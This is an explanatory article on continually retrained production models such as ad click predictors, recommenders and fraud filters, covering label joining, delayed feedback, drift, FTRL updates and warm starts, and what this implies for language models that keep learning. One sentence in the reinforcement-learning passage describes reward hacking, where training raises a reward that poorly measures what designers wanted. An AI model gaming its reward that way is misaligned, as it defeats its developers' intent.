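# Production systems that retrain continuously, and what they predict for AI models that keep learning

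## What it means for a deployed system to keep learning

Continual training means repeatedly updating a machine-learning model after its release, on data that arrives while people use it. Internet companies have done this for well over a decade, mostly with ad-click predictors, recommenders, spam filters and fraud detectors, which predict what a person will click, watch, report or dispute. The people whose behaviour these models predict also produce the training data, usually without intending to.

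A model here is a set of numbers, called weights, that a program combines with a description of a case to compute a prediction. A large ad model has billions of weights. Training changes them so that the predictions are closer to the recorded outcomes.

### Four systems and the outcomes they learn from

Search advertising is the clearest case. *Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan, Holt and colleagues, 2013) describes the system that Google ran at the time. When a user types a query, Google matches it to ads through keywords that advertisers have chosen. An auction then decides which ads appear, in what order and at what price, based on the advertisers' bids and the estimated probability that the user will click each ad if it appears. A model estimates that probability from the query, the text of the ad and some metadata, and it learns from whether the user clicked. Google earns money only when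 somebody clicks, so bad estimates cost it directly. The click-through rate, the share of showings that lead to a click, is usually far below 50%, so most of the examples are non-clicks.

A recommender picks posts, videos or films instead of ads, and its outcome is messier. *GenPage* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that lays out the Netflix homepage. The model's inputs include the member's past plays, trailer views and thumbs-ups, the profile's language, the device and the time of day. The member may then play a few titles, give a thumbs-up, and abandon some titles after trying them. Netflix turns these responses into one number per title. A series finished in a night scores higher than a film watched for ten minutes, and an abandoned title scores below zero. Netflix tuned that scale with experiments, so the outcome is partly a design decision.

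A spam filter estimates whether a message or post is unwanted from its wording, its links and the sender's record. A fraud detector does the same for a payment or a new account, using details such as the amount, the device and the account's history. The labels for both come from users who report content, human reviewers, and cardholders who dispute a charge, sometimes weeks after the purchase. *Applied Machine Learning at Facebook*, by Hazelwood, Bird and colleagues, describes the company's systems around the end of 2017. It lists spam detection and payments among the uses of Sigma, a single framework that had hundreds of distinct models in production every day. Spammers, unlike Netflix members, have a reason to study the model and rewrite their messages until they get through.

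### Once around the loop

All four systems run the same loop. When someone searches for running shoes, the model *predicts* a click probability for each candidate ad. The auction *acts* on the predictions, and a few ads appear on the page. The server *logs* the ads it showed and the inputs the model had at that moment. In the *labelling* step, a joining program matches any click to the logged record, and showings that draw no click within some waiting period become negative examples. This step can be slow. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022) point out in *Monolith*, an account of ByteDance's recommendation system, that a user may take days to buy something they saw. Another program *trains* the model on the labelled examples. Engineers or an automatic test *check* the new version, often on recent data left out of training. The company then *publishes* it by copying the new weights to the machines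 that answer users, which use them to make predictions for the next search for running shoes.

*Look Before You Launch* (2026) shows how routine the last steps of deployment can be, though its model is a tool for engineers. The model forecasts how fast a training job will run on a given type of hardware. Every night, a scheduled job retrains it on the last 30 days of records, about 750,000 of them, holding out the newest day for testing. The job saves the result as a numbered version that nobody can alter, then moves a pointer to it. Programs that need a forecast load the version the pointer indicates, so a new model goes live without a code change. Moving the pointer back to an older version is called a rollback.

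When a deployed model keeps learning, its outputs affect its later training data, which engineers call a feedback loop. An ad system's log, for example, has outcomes only for the ads that earlier versions of the model showed. One partial remedy is exploration, which means showing some items that the model rates low so that it can learn about them.

### What training changes, and how anyone can tell whether it helped

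Google's 2013 ad model was a logistic regression, about the simplest model that does this job. Each feature of the case (this word in the query, this advertiser, this country) has one weight. The model adds up the weights of the features that are present and converts the sum *s* into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A sum of 0 gives 50%, and a sum of −2 gives about 12%. Once the outcome *y* is in, 1 for a click and 0 for none, a gradient step moves each weight a little in the direction that would have made the prediction less wrong:

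new weight = old weight − η · (p − y) · x

Here *x* is the feature's value, 1 if it is present and 0 if not, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Suppose three features are present, their weights add up to −2, and η is 0.1. The model then estimates an 11.9% chance of a click. If the user clicks, p − y is about −0.88, each of the three weights rises by 0.088, and the estimate for the same ad in the same situation rises to 15%. If the user does not click, each weight falls by 0.012 and the estimate falls to 11.5%. A rare click therefore changes the weights much more than another non-click does. The weights of absent features do not change. Google's production algorithm used a refined version of this rule with the same basic form.

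Newer systems use neural networks with two kinds of weights. An embedding table holds a vector (a list of numbers) for every user, video, advertiser or other identifier, and the model looks up only the rows it needs. The dense weights are shared parameters that every prediction uses. Training on one person's click changes that person's row, the item's row, and the dense weights a little. At ByteDance, the tables make up most of the model. Liu and colleagues report that production models are usually several terabytes, and they describe one recommender with around 1,000 tables.

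The standard score for such models is AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Random scoring gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. Wang and colleagues explain that a rise from 0.91 to 0.92 means the share of pairs in the wrong order falls from 9% to 8%, a gain they rarely see from a single change to a mature system. AUC measures only the order of the scores, so a model that overstated every click probability by the same factor would keep its AUC but still distort the ad auction.

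AUC is also computed from recorded data, which cannot show how people would have behaved with a different model. To find out, companies run A/B tests, in which they give randomly chosen users different versions and compare the outcomes. Netflix tested five versions of its new homepage model against the old system for 14 days. The best one raised the company's main engagement measure by 0.24% (95% confidence interval 0.17% to 0.30%), which Wang and colleagues count among the largest gains from an algorithm in recent years. When effects are this small, a service needs a great many users to tell a good update from a bad one.

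Reinforcement learning is another way to train on user behaviour. The model produces an output, a program computes a reward from what the user did or from an automatic check, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. A click prediction can be checked against whether the user clicked, but a reward has no correct value to converge on. Training will raise the reward even if it is a poor measure of what the designers wanted, a failure called reward hacking. Netflix has tried reinforcement learning on whole homepages offline, but as of June 2026 it had not shown the results to members.

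### From every few months to every minute

A company that retrains a model must decide how often to do it and which weights to start from. A full retrain starts from fresh initial weights and trains on a stretch of stored data. A warm start continues training from the previous checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights. Online training is the extreme case of a warm start, updating the weights as each new example streams in. Full retrains tend to happen less often than warm starts, though not always. The hardware forecaster above gets a full retrain every night, while *A Large Scale Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation Framework and Its Applications* (2025) describes a weekly warm start for a system at Snap.

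The time and expense of training explain much of the variety in how systems retrain. Retraining the Netflix homepage model from scratch every day would be too expensive, so the company periodically trains it on a long history and, on the days between, continues from the previous day's checkpoint. Each daily update mixes new data with a sample of old data to guard against catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities because recent training covered only new material. According to a summary of Netflix's engineering in ZenML's *LLMOps database*, the company trains a foundation model from scratch every month and fine-tunes it every day. *TBGRecall* (2025) describes an online shop where training on a single day's new data could take up to five days. The shop's engineers split the users at random into ten groups and train each update on one group, so the new model is out by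 the next day.

In the systems that update most often, parts of the same model update at different rates. ByteDance continues training after release, sending changed rows of the embedding tables to the serving machines at intervals of minutes and the dense weights once a day, preferably when traffic is lowest. *Causality Enhancement for Cross-Domain Recommendation* (2025) describes a similar split, with daily training of the full model and updates within the day that change only the embedding tables.

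| Interval | What gets the update | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Several months | Facebook's general image-understanding model | Hazelwood and colleagues |
| A week | Facebook's translation and speech recognition | Hazelwood and colleagues |
| A day | Netflix's homepage model; ByteDance's dense weights | Wang and colleagues; Liu and colleagues |
| Less than a day | Facebook's Sigma models (spam, payments and others) | Hazelwood and colleagues |
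| An hour | Facebook's search models | Hazelwood and colleagues |
| Minutes | ByteDance's embedding tables | Liu and colleagues |

The Facebook rows are nearly nine years old, but their order makes sense because what people search for changes faster than what a dog looks like in a photo. Facebook also looked at what would happen if it could not retrain, and found that an ads model one day old was measurably worse than one an hour old, a loss called staleness.

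### When the relation changes, and when only the inputs do

Models go stale because the world changes, and it can change in two ways. One is concept drift, which *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama et al., 2014) defines as a change over time in the relation between a model's inputs *x* and the outcome *y*, so that the same *x* now goes with a different *y*. The survey's example is a person who follows online news. The stories are of the same sort as before, but the reader's interests have changed, say from football to house prices, so they no longer click on articles they would have clicked on last month.

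A change in the inputs alone alters how often each kind of case turns up but leaves that relation intact. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) gives the example of a business that makes predictions about its customers from socio-economic factors, and whose customer base changes over time. If the customer base gets older, the business has more sixty-year-old customers, but they behave as sixty-year-old customers did before.

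After concept drift the old weights are wrong, and only fresh outcomes can show by how much. After a pure input change, a model that was accurate for every kind of case needs no new weights, though its average scores will still move. McMahan and colleagues make this point about Google's ads. Click rates differ between countries and between queries, so the averages shift over a single day, and the usual error measures would shift with them even if every prediction were perfect. Real models are never accurate for every kind of case, so retraining also helps when an input change brings many cases that training barely covered.

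The literature uses the terms for drift loosely. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) counts any change in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes as concept drift, while *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) lists "virtual drift" and "data drift" as names for a change in the inputs. *Active learning for data streams* (2023) notes that changes in the inputs and changes in their relationship to outcomes often occur together, and cites shifts in consumer behaviour after COVID-19 as an example of drift.

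### The language model's different calendar

A typical large language model keeps the same weights from one release to the next. Its developer trains it on a large and mostly fixed body of text, adjusts its behaviour with further training, and releases it. Conversations with users may help train a later version, but they don't change the current one. *Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares this with training for recommendation systems. In its example, a language-model run lasts three weeks and uses a dataset that engineers prepared in advance. A typical recommendation job at Meta lasts about two and a half hours and draws on a source that keeps growing, and the company's largest ad models process tens of billions of examples a day.

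Slower drift is one reason for the difference. Liu and colleagues argue that linguistic patterns barely develop over centuries, whereas a user's interests can shift from one minute to the next. That is fair for grammar but much less so for what people ask a language model about, since news, prices and software versions change every week. Developers have mostly dealt with this by adding new material to the model's input, for instance through web search, and recommenders do the same. Netflix's homepage model responds quickly to what a member has just done because those actions go into its input, and the effect fades after a day or two. None of this requires changing the weights, so the case for updating a language model's weights during use has to rest on things that a longer input cannot supply.

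Some developers have already updated language models in use, from Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016 to a few recent products that train on their users' reactions. As more do so, the logs, checkpoints, tests on held-out data and A/B tests used in older production systems ought to carry over, because they do not depend much on what a model produces. It is doubtful that other parts of the older experience will. A recommender can automatically record whether a user clicked, but nothing comparable records whether a piece of legal advice was sound. The fastest updates in a recommender also go into table rows that belong to one user or one item, so a mistake stays fairly local. A language model, however, consists almost entirely of dense weights that every user shares, and ByteDance updates weights of that kind in its recommender only once a day.

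Still, dense weights can be updated frequently. Netflix's homepage model is a transformer, like today's language models, and the company trains it further every day. *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) describes daily training on user logs for another generative recommender. But the version of the Netflix model that served users had only about 200 million weights, far fewer than a frontier language model, and it can output only an arrangement of rows and titles.

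## How user behaviour becomes training data

To turn one showing of a running-shoe ad into a training example, the company needs the features the model used and the outcome that followed. The features are already on the machine that answered the query. The outcome happens on the user's phone and reaches the company through a separate log, which could take a second or three weeks. If the user never clicks, no log entry arrives.

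### Pairing the features with the click

Liu and colleagues describe how ByteDance joins the two records. The company uses message queues, which are logs that some programs append to while others read. One queue carries features and another carries user actions, such as clicks and likes. A program called the online joiner reads both. Records can arrive in any order, so every request has a unique key, and the joiner pairs the features and actions that share a key. It writes the finished example to a third queue.

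The joiner has to keep the features until an action arrives, but several days' worth would not fit in memory, so ByteDance moves features that have waited longer than a set time to a store on disk. When an action arrives, the joiner looks in memory first and then on disk, so it can still match a purchase on Thursday to an ad from Monday.

The queue of finished examples supplies both kinds of training. The online training program reads straight from it. Another program copies the same examples to long-term storage, which ByteDance uses to retrain on past data when it changes a model's architecture. Meta similarly saves its stream of examples to data-warehouse tables every hour, for experiments and for preparing new models, according to *Versioned Late Materialization for Ultra-Long Sequence Training in Recommendation Systems at Scale* (Guo, Song and colleagues, 2026).

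Some traffic should not become training data. The pipeline in *Sona Technical Report* (2026) filters out fraud and bots, and a check on history length keeps users with very short histories from dominating the updates. It also drops traffic served by probe or evaluation models, because users' responses to those models would otherwise enter the main model's training data. The remaining examples go through a message queue to the training program, and an updated model reaches users every 10 minutes.

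### Why the features have to come from the moment of serving

A system could save storage by logging only the key and the outcome and looking up the features in the company's databases when training starts, but the databases change in the meantime. Suppose one feature counts the running-shoe pages a user has opened in the past week. When the ad appears, the count is 0. The user clicks and then browses six pages of shoes. If the training program looks up the count an hour later, it finds 6, and the example pairs a high count with a click, although the click caused the high count. A model trained on many such examples will rely heavily on this feature. It will do very well on recorded data and worse with real users, because the page views that follow a click haven't happened yet when the model makes its prediction.

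Guo and colleagues call this future leakage, and consider it the most harmful kind of mismatch between training and serving. Such a mismatch is called training-serving skew, which *Feature Freshness Budgets for Real-Time ML Inference Under Stream Lag* (2026) defines as a discrepancy between the feature values a model receives in training and in production. Skew can also arise when a company computes a feature with one piece of code for training and another for serving, and the two produce different values. Logging the value the model used in production avoids both problems, because the training program never has to recompute it.

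The standard practice is to freeze all the features at serving time and store a full copy with every example, which takes a lot of storage. If a person opens an app 20 times a day and the model reads a history of 10,000 events each time, the company stores 200,000 events a day for that one person, almost all of them duplicates. Guo and colleagues analysed one of Meta's recommendation products and found that, with very long histories, storing, moving and preparing the training data used more resources than the training itself.

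Their solution relies on programs adding new events to the end of such histories and never changing the old ones. Meta still logs the most recent events in full. For the older events, it logs only the start and end times, the number of events and an optional checksum, and the training program later reads those events from a single stored copy. This wouldn't work for the shoe-page count, since a program overwrites that number whenever it changes. Engineers still have to log the values of such features as they were served to the model.

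### Discarding non-clicks and correcting for it

Once features and outcomes are joined, the data contains far too many non-clicks, each of which changes the weights very little. Google's 2013 system discarded most of them. McMahan and colleagues explain that it kept every query with at least one clicked ad, and a fraction *r* of the queries with no clicks. Google sampled whole queries because many features depend on the query's text, so the system can compute them once for all the ads on a page.

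Suppose 1,000 queries each show one ad, and 20 of the ads are clicked. If the training sample keeps every click but only 10% of the non-clicks, it contains 20 clicks and 98 non-clicks. Its click rate is 20/118, or 16.9%, while the true rate is 2%. A model trained on this sample without correction would overstate click probabilities about eightfold, and the auction would use those probabilities to set prices.

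Google's correction is to give each example from a clickless query a weight of 1/*r*, here 10, which makes its gradient step ten times as large. The 98 non-clicks then count as 980, and the rate is 20/1,000, or 2%. The argument for this takes one line. If an example has a probability *s* of staying in the sample and gets the weight 1/*s* when it does, then its average contribution to the training objective is

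s · (1/s) · loss = loss

which is what it would have contributed to the full data. McMahan and colleagues report that even fairly aggressive subsampling had a very mild effect on accuracy, and that the exact value of *r* made little difference.

ByteDance also discards non-clicks but makes its correction when the model serves predictions. The correction works on the odds, meaning clicks divided by non-clicks. Discarding 90% of the non-clicks multiplies the odds by 10, whatever the ad or the user. In the example, they go from 20/980, or 0.0204, to 20/98, or 0.204. The sum *s* that a logistic model converts into a probability is the natural logarithm of the odds, so the sampling has added ln 10, or about 2.30, to every sum. The serving program subtracts it again:

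corrected s = s − ln(1/r)

For the average showing, the sum is −1.59 before the correction and −3.89 after it, which gives 2% again.

The two methods agree in this example, but they can go wrong in different ways. The weighted method counts each remaining non-click ten times, which also magnifies any peculiarities in that sample. The serving-time method fails if the training and serving programs use different values of *r*. If an engineer reduced *r* to 5% and forgot to change the constant in the serving program, the model would estimate 3.9% for our 2% ad. AUC would not reveal the mistake, since the ranking stays the same. Neither method helps with ads that the model rated too low to show.

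### Outcomes that come after the training step

Both corrections assume that the company knows which showings were non-clicks, but it can only infer this once the joiner's waiting period is over. The wait can be fairly short for clicks, but it is much longer for conversions, the actions advertisers really want, such as a purchase or a sign-up. Chapelle's *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014) notes that a conversion can come up to a month after the ad. *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (2022) reports that in a public dataset from Criteo, an advertising company, 58.7% of conversions came on the first day and the rest were spread over a long period. If the company waits 30 days, its labels are right, but the newest example the model has learned from is a month old. If it waits one day, about 41% of the conversions enter the training data as negatives,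 and the model underestimates the conversion rate.

Some labels are even harder to get. An online shop that wants to predict purchases net of refunds has to wait for the purchase and then for any refund, a problem that *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction* (2026) addresses. A fraud team may never learn whether a payment was fraudulent unless somebody investigates it.

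Chapelle's answer was to treat a missing conversion as evidence whose strength grows with time. He trained two models together, one for the probability *p* that the user will ever convert and one for the delay. If delays follow an exponential distribution with rate λ, the probability that no conversion has arrived *t* days after the click is

(1 − p) + p · e^(−λt)

The first term covers users who will never convert, and the second covers users who will but haven't yet. Suppose *p* is 10% and the average delay is five days, so that λ is 0.2. A user who hasn't converted after one day still has an 8.3% chance of doing so, so the click is only weak evidence of a negative. After 30 days the chance is 0.03%, and the click is almost certainly a negative. After training, the production system uses only the model of *p*.

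But the training program has to track how long each click has gone unresolved, which means repeatedly storing snapshots of the data. In *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction*, Ktena, Tejani and colleagues (2019) thought this would take too many resources at Twitter, where they wanted to predict clicks on video ads. They also wanted to avoid waiting, because campaigns on Twitter changed so quickly that even a five-minute delay in updating the model could be very damaging, according to the company's internal results.

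So Twitter didn't wait at all. Every showing entered the training stream at once as a negative. If the user clicked later, the same showing entered again as a positive. The labels of clicked showings are therefore wrong at first, but they are wrong in a way that simple arithmetic can describe. Suppose 10,000 showings lead to 200 conversions (the sums are the same for clicks). The stream contains 10,000 negatives and 200 positives, and the share of positives is 200/10,200, or 1.96%. In general, if the true rate is *p*, the share of positives in the stream is

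b = p / (1 + p)

and solving for *p* gives

p = b / (1 − b)

Twitter could let the model learn *b*, the share of positives in the training data, and convert its output to the true rate *p* with the formula *b*/(1 − *b*). In the example, 0.0196/0.9804 gives 2%. Twitter could also have the model learn *p* directly by giving each positive a weight of 1 + *p* and each negative a weight of (1 − *p*)(1 + *p*), using the model's current estimate in place of the unknown *p*. The 200 positives then count as 204 and the 10,000 negatives as 9,996, and 204/10,200 is 2%.

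At a rate of 2% the duplicates hardly matter, but at 50% they would lower the estimate to 33%. A bigger weakness is that the formula works only when all the positives have arrived. If a campaign started this morning and its conversions came in at the pace of the Criteo data, the stream would hold about 117 of the 200 by tonight, and the formula would return 1.2%. Ktena and colleagues acknowledge that updates from false negatives always come before the updates that compensate for them, and they leave time-dependent weights to future work.

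### How much the corrections gain

Ktena and colleagues tested these ideas on a neural network, first on stored data and then for a week on live traffic. They scored each model by the percentage by which it reduced prediction error compared with always guessing the average click rate. They also tested a third correction, which reverses the earlier negative step whenever a positive arrives.

| Method | Score on stored data | Score on live traffic | Revenue per 1,000 ad requests |
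|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 7.81 | 7.68 | baseline |
| Reversing the earlier negative step | 13.57 | 12.27 | +37%, before it failed |
| Weighting the examples | 13.54 | 13.39 | +55% |
| Converting the output with b/(1 − b) | 13.58 | 13.37 | +54% |

The corrected models were clearly better than the uncorrected one, but the revenue figures should be discounted heavily. Each version served only 1% of traffic, and the experiment ignored advertisers' budgets, so a model that predicted more clicks could keep spending after a real campaign would have run out of money. The paper also warns that revenue per request can go up simply because the system serves more ads. The method of reversing the step was as good as the others on stored data, but its weights diverged within two days of continual training, meaning that the updates grew out of control.

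Chapelle's delay model also did better than no correction on Twitter's stored data, scoring 12.11, but the methods that need less computation beat it. On Criteo's public conversion data, with a simple logistic regression, it scored 17.32, almost the same as the 17.26 for ordinary training. The gain from a correction evidently depends a good deal on the data and the model.

Another experiment at Twitter compared training immediately with waiting. The engineers trained on two days of data and tested on the next four hours. The score was 8.02 with a one-hour wait before labelling, 11.21 with a nine-hour wait, and 11.47 with no wait and a correction for false negatives. Wrong labels therefore lowered the score considerably, and a longer wait recovered most of the loss. The small gap between the last two scores is hard to reconcile with the claim that five minutes of delay is very damaging. The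 claim may still be true of live traffic, where new campaigns appear every hour, but the paper gives no numbers for it.

A nine-hour wait does little for a purchase that takes two weeks. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *TWICE*, deal with this case for Kwai, an app run by the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou. They start from a simple relation:

short-window rate = long-window rate × share of buyers who buy within the short window

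If 1.2% of users buy within a day of clicking, and they make up 60% of all eventual buyers, then 2% will buy in the end. But 1.2% would also fit an eventual rate of 3%, with 40% of buyers doing so on the first day. Labels from the first day alone can't distinguish these two cases, so the system has to learn the delays from purchases made later.

Kwai therefore trains different parts of the model on the two kinds of evidence. The main part predicts whether the user will ever convert. It trains on each click once, after the short window, with whatever label the click has by then. Late conversions train only a small delay model, so the main part's training data has no duplicates to correct.

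Raw counts of conversion delays can mislead when the number of clicks varies. If an advertiser ran a big promotion a week ago, today's conversions will include an unusual number with a seven-day delay. Buyers would appear to have become slower in a raw tally, even though the cause is the extra clicks on the day of the promotion. Li and colleagues adjust for this by logging the model's predicted conversion rate for every click when it happens, then adding up the predictions to estimate how many conversions each past period should produce. The model's own past predictions therefore become part of its training data. Li and colleagues say that the method is exact only if those predictions are right on average and the delays within each group of similar clicks stay stable, and that production meets these conditions only approximately.

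The system resumes training every hour from the previous checkpoint, using only the records that have arrived since. In an A/B test it raised revenue by 1.858% and conversions by 2.061%, and Kuaishou then used it for all of Kwai's ad traffic. These gains are far smaller than Twitter's 55%, but they are probably a better guide to how much a correction improves a mature system. This is because Twitter's comparison model had no correction for late clicks, while an ad business of Kwai's size had presumably been handling late conversions in some way for years.

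## How the weights are updated from a stream

Once an example has its label, the training program calculates how far to move each weight. A plain gradient step uses one learning rate for all weights and leaves nearly every feature in the data with a nonzero weight, even a misspelled query that never appears again. This is wasteful in a model with billions of features. Google's 2013 ad system instead used an algorithm called FTRL-Proximal, which has a separate learning rate for each weight. McMahan and colleagues describe it in enough detail to follow by hand.

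### Keeping most weights at zero

FTRL stands for "Follow The Regularized Leader". After each example, the algorithm sets a weight *w* to the value that minimises

G · w + ½ Σ σₛ (w − wₛ)² + λ₁ |w|

Here *G* is the sum of the weight's gradients so far. Each gradient is (p − y) · x, the prediction error times the feature's value. The term G · w pushes the weight in the direction that would have reduced past errors. The middle sum penalises distance from each earlier value *wₛ* of the weight, which keeps changes gradual. The factors σₛ come from the learning rate. The last term adds a penalty of λ₁ times the weight's absolute value. When λ₁ is zero, the algorithm produces the same weights as ordinary gradient descent.

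Nobody could store every past value of a billion weights, but the algebra reduces the history to two numbers per feature. One is *n*, the sum of the squared gradients. The other, *z*, combines *G* with the effect of the earlier weights. For each example, the program does the following:

1. It computes the weight of every feature that is present. The weight is 0 if |z| ≤ λ₁. Otherwise w = −(z − sign(z) · λ₁) / ((β + √n)/α + λ₂).
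2. It adds up these weights and converts the sum into a probability *p*.
3. Once the label *y* is in, it computes the gradient g = (p − y) · x for each of these features.
4. It computes σ = (√(n + g²) − √n)/α, then changes *z* to z + g − σ · w and *n* to n + g².

Engineers choose the constants α, β, λ₁ and λ₂, where λ₂ adds a mild extra pull towards zero. Suppose α is 0.1, β and λ₁ are 1, and λ₂ is 0. The word "marathon" appears in a query for the first time, so its *z*, *n* and weight are all 0. The other features add up to −2, so the model estimates an 11.9% chance of a click. The user clicks. The gradient is −0.881, so *z* becomes −0.881 and *n* becomes 0.776. Because |z| is still below 1, the weight stays at 0. If the same thing happens again, *z* reaches −1.762, *n* reaches 1.552, and the weight becomes 0.762/22.46, or 0.034. With these settings, a feature that occurs only once can't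 get a nonzero weight, because its gradient is always smaller than 1. If the users hadn't clicked, the word would have needed nine showings to get a nonzero weight.

Google wanted weights to be exactly zero because it copied the trained model to many data centres, and zero weights take up no space. Adding the same penalty λ₁ to plain gradient descent shrinks the weights but almost never makes them exactly zero. McMahan and colleagues compared FTRL-Proximal with three alternatives, using AUC loss, which is 1 − AUC. RDA kept 3% more nonzero weights than FTRL-Proximal and had 0.6% more AUC loss, which was a significant amount for Google. FOBOS matched FTRL-Proximal's accuracy but needed 38% more nonzero weights. The simplest alternative ignored each feature until it had appeared a set number of times, then used ordinary gradient descent. At equal accuracy, it had more than three times as many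 nonzero weights as FTRL-Proximal.

### A learning rate for every weight

The sum *n* also sets the learning rate. For each weight, the rate is

η = α / (β + √(sum of squared gradients))

With α at 0.1 and β at 1, the weight for a new feature starts with a learning rate of 0.1. Once its squared gradients add up to 81, the rate falls to 0.1/(1 + 9), or 0.01. McMahan and colleagues explain the idea with ten coins, each with its own chance of landing heads. If one coin is flipped far more often than another, the program should adjust its estimate for that coin in smaller steps. A single rate shared by all the coins would fall over time even for a coin that had never been flipped.

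Google's system replaced the exact sum of squared gradients for each feature with the approximation PN/(P + N), where *P* counts the feature's clicks and *N* its non-clicks. Under this formula, a feature with a 2% click rate reaches a sum of 81 after roughly 4,100 showings. McMahan and colleagues call the approximation ruthless, but found that the resulting learning rates worked just as well. It saved memory because engineers often trained many variants of a model at once, and all of them could share the two counts.

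Separate rates cut AUC loss by 11.2% compared with one global rate, after the engineers had tuned α for each version. They considered a 1% reduction large.

### Why an old model changes slowly

The formula shrinks a weight's steps as its history grows, which is reasonable only if the world stays the same. Suppose an ad's true click rate doubles from 2% to 4%. The sum that the model converts into a probability has to rise by 0.71. If one weight with a rate of 0.01 makes the whole change, its average step at first is 0.01 × 0.02, or 0.0002, so the correction takes more than 3,500 showings. With a hundred times as much history, it takes more than 32,000. For a feature that appears equally often every day, the correction time grows roughly with the square root of the model's age, so a four-year-old model takes about twice as long as a one-year-old model to adjust to the same change.

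*ADADELTA* (2012) identified this problem in AdaGrad, an optimizer whose rates also shrink and eventually approach zero. It replaces the full sum with a running average in which old gradients fade. Adam, now the most common optimizer for neural networks, also uses fading averages, but *CAdam* (2024) found that Adam still responds slowly to shifts in the data and is vulnerable to noisy examples. CAdam moves a weight only when the newest gradient points in the same direction as the recent average. *On the Adaptation to Concept Drift for CTR Prediction* (2022) reports that larger steps help a click model keep up with drift but make it less robust.

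Google nevertheless kept the shrinking learning rates. *On the Factory Floor* (Anil, Gadanho and colleagues, 2022) describes the later neural network for search ads, which had billions of weights and trained on more than a hundred billion examples. Most popular schedules for lowering a learning rate require knowing when training will end, and an online model has no end date. The engineers found that such schedules did worse than AdaGrad's, which worked well once they had tuned the starting value of its sum of squared gradients.

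There are probably two reasons the slowdown did little harm. New ads and advertisers bring new weights with full learning rates, so the model can learn much of the change in an ad market without changing its old weights. Google also limited how far back the training data went, and a model trained from scratch on a limited period starts with its sums at zero. Its 2013 system also applied a small correction to the model's output to match predicted click rates to observed ones. In its simplest form, the correction had only two numbers to fit. McMahan and colleagues present it as a remedy for bias in general, but a correction that small could also compensate for some of the lag.

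### Embedding rows that come and go

In a deep recommender, each batch of examples changes all the dense weights but only the embedding rows of the users and items in it. So a dense weight gets many updates quickly and then moves in small steps, while the row of a video uploaded this morning can still move a lot. Liu and colleagues observed this difference in speed at ByteDance and attribute it to the optimizer's momentum, a running average of gradients, which builds up over huge amounts of data for the dense weights. The system in *Causality Enhancement for Cross-Domain Recommendation* trains only its embedding tables during the day, keeping the dense weights frozen so that one of the model's learned descriptions of each user stays stable enough to store and reuse.

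The tables grow as users and items arrive, and the simplest way to limit them is to let several identifiers share a row. Liu and colleagues tried this on 25 million public film ratings, with about 8% of user identifiers sharing rows, and the model was worse from the first pass through the data onwards. An internal test on a production model had the same result. ByteDance therefore avoids shared rows and limits the tables in other ways. An identifier gets a row only after it has appeared a set number of times, and a random filter then keeps out some of those that qualify. Popular identifiers may occur millions of times and unpopular ones fewer than ten, which is too few to train a useful row. Rows also expire after a period without activity, which engineers set separately for each table because some features depend more than others on old information.

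Google had a similar admission rule in 2013. In some of its models, half of the distinct features occurred only once in billions of examples. FTRL-Proximal kept these out of the served model, but the training machines still had to store their *z* and *n*. Google therefore used a counting Bloom filter, a compact structure that estimates how often each feature has appeared, and gave a feature its own entry only after it had occurred more than twice. This saved 66% of the memory used in training and raised AUC loss by 0.008%.

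Under such rules, new items have no vector of their own when a service most needs to learn about them. Wang and colleagues describe how Netflix uses fallback vectors instead. A new title starts with a copy of the fallback vector for titles, and a new homepage row starts with a copy of the one for rows. During training, the program randomly replaces a small share of known titles and rows with their fallbacks, so the dense weights learn to handle unfamiliar items.

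Expiry has no counterpart in a language model, because a model that trains on an account's conversations doesn't store what it learns in a separate row for that account. In a system that keeps a row for each account, engineers can delete the row if the account turns out to be a bot, although some of the account's influence will remain in the dense weights.

### One pass through the past

Production teams usually train a click model on each past example only once, in the order in which the examples occurred. Liu and colleagues note that this differs from other deep learning. Anil and colleagues explain that every example can serve as both test and training data, because the model scores it before training on it, and that the same program can handle years of logs and this minute's clicks. Training in time order also means that the most recent updates to the weights come from the newest data.

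Overfitting is another reason to make only one pass over the data. If a user identifier occurs once, with a click, its row contains a trace of that click after the first pass. On a second pass, the dense weights can reduce their errors by relying on such traces, which the rows of new users don't contain. Liu and colleagues saw no overfitting over several passes on the film ratings, as long as each identifier had its own row. But that dataset has about 150 ratings per user, so it is a weak test of this problem.

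The right number of passes also depends on the step size. *A Unified Batch Online Learning Framework for Click Prediction* (Iyer, Acharya and colleagues, 2018) describes daily updates to a click model for Microsoft's search ads, each on about two million examples. With a small, constant learning rate, five to ten passes over the new day's data worked best. Two or three were too few, and with fifty or more the model fitted that day too closely and did worse on the next.

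### Continuing from the old weights or starting afresh

Those daily updates were warm starts, and Iyer and colleagues tested two ways to stop them from overwriting what earlier data had taught the model. They could stop after a few passes, or they could train to completion while penalising distance from the old weights, by minimising

loss on the new data + (λ/2) · ‖w − w_old‖²

Limiting the number of passes and penalising distance from the old weights have nearly the same effect. If the gradient *g* hardly changes along the way, *k* passes with step size α move the weights by α · k · g, and the penalised minimum lies g/λ from the old weights. The two distances are equal when α · k · λ = 1. The experiments supported this, as ten passes at a step size of 0.00001 gave almost the same gains as a λ of 10,000. The model overfitted the new day's data when λ was 1,000 or less, and hardly learned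 from it when λ was 100,000 or more.

The engineers then compared the daily warm start with a full daily retrain on the previous week's data. The warm start did better on several days, and the retrained model had large drops when the data changed abruptly. For example, when the week includes Labor Day, a seventh of the training data comes from a day with unusual queries and users. A warm-started model that had not been updated for over two months even beat a model trained from scratch only about a month before the test.

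This comparison may overstate the advantage of warm starts, because the models also differed in how much data they had seen. The warm-started model had learned from months of clicks and the retrained one from a single week. A retrain on three months of data might have closed the gap. The model was also a logistic regression on features from a fixed set of decision trees, which has a single best setting for any given data and so cannot get stuck in a poor one. Iyer and colleagues started four versions a week apart, and after about a month of updates all four performed about equally well.

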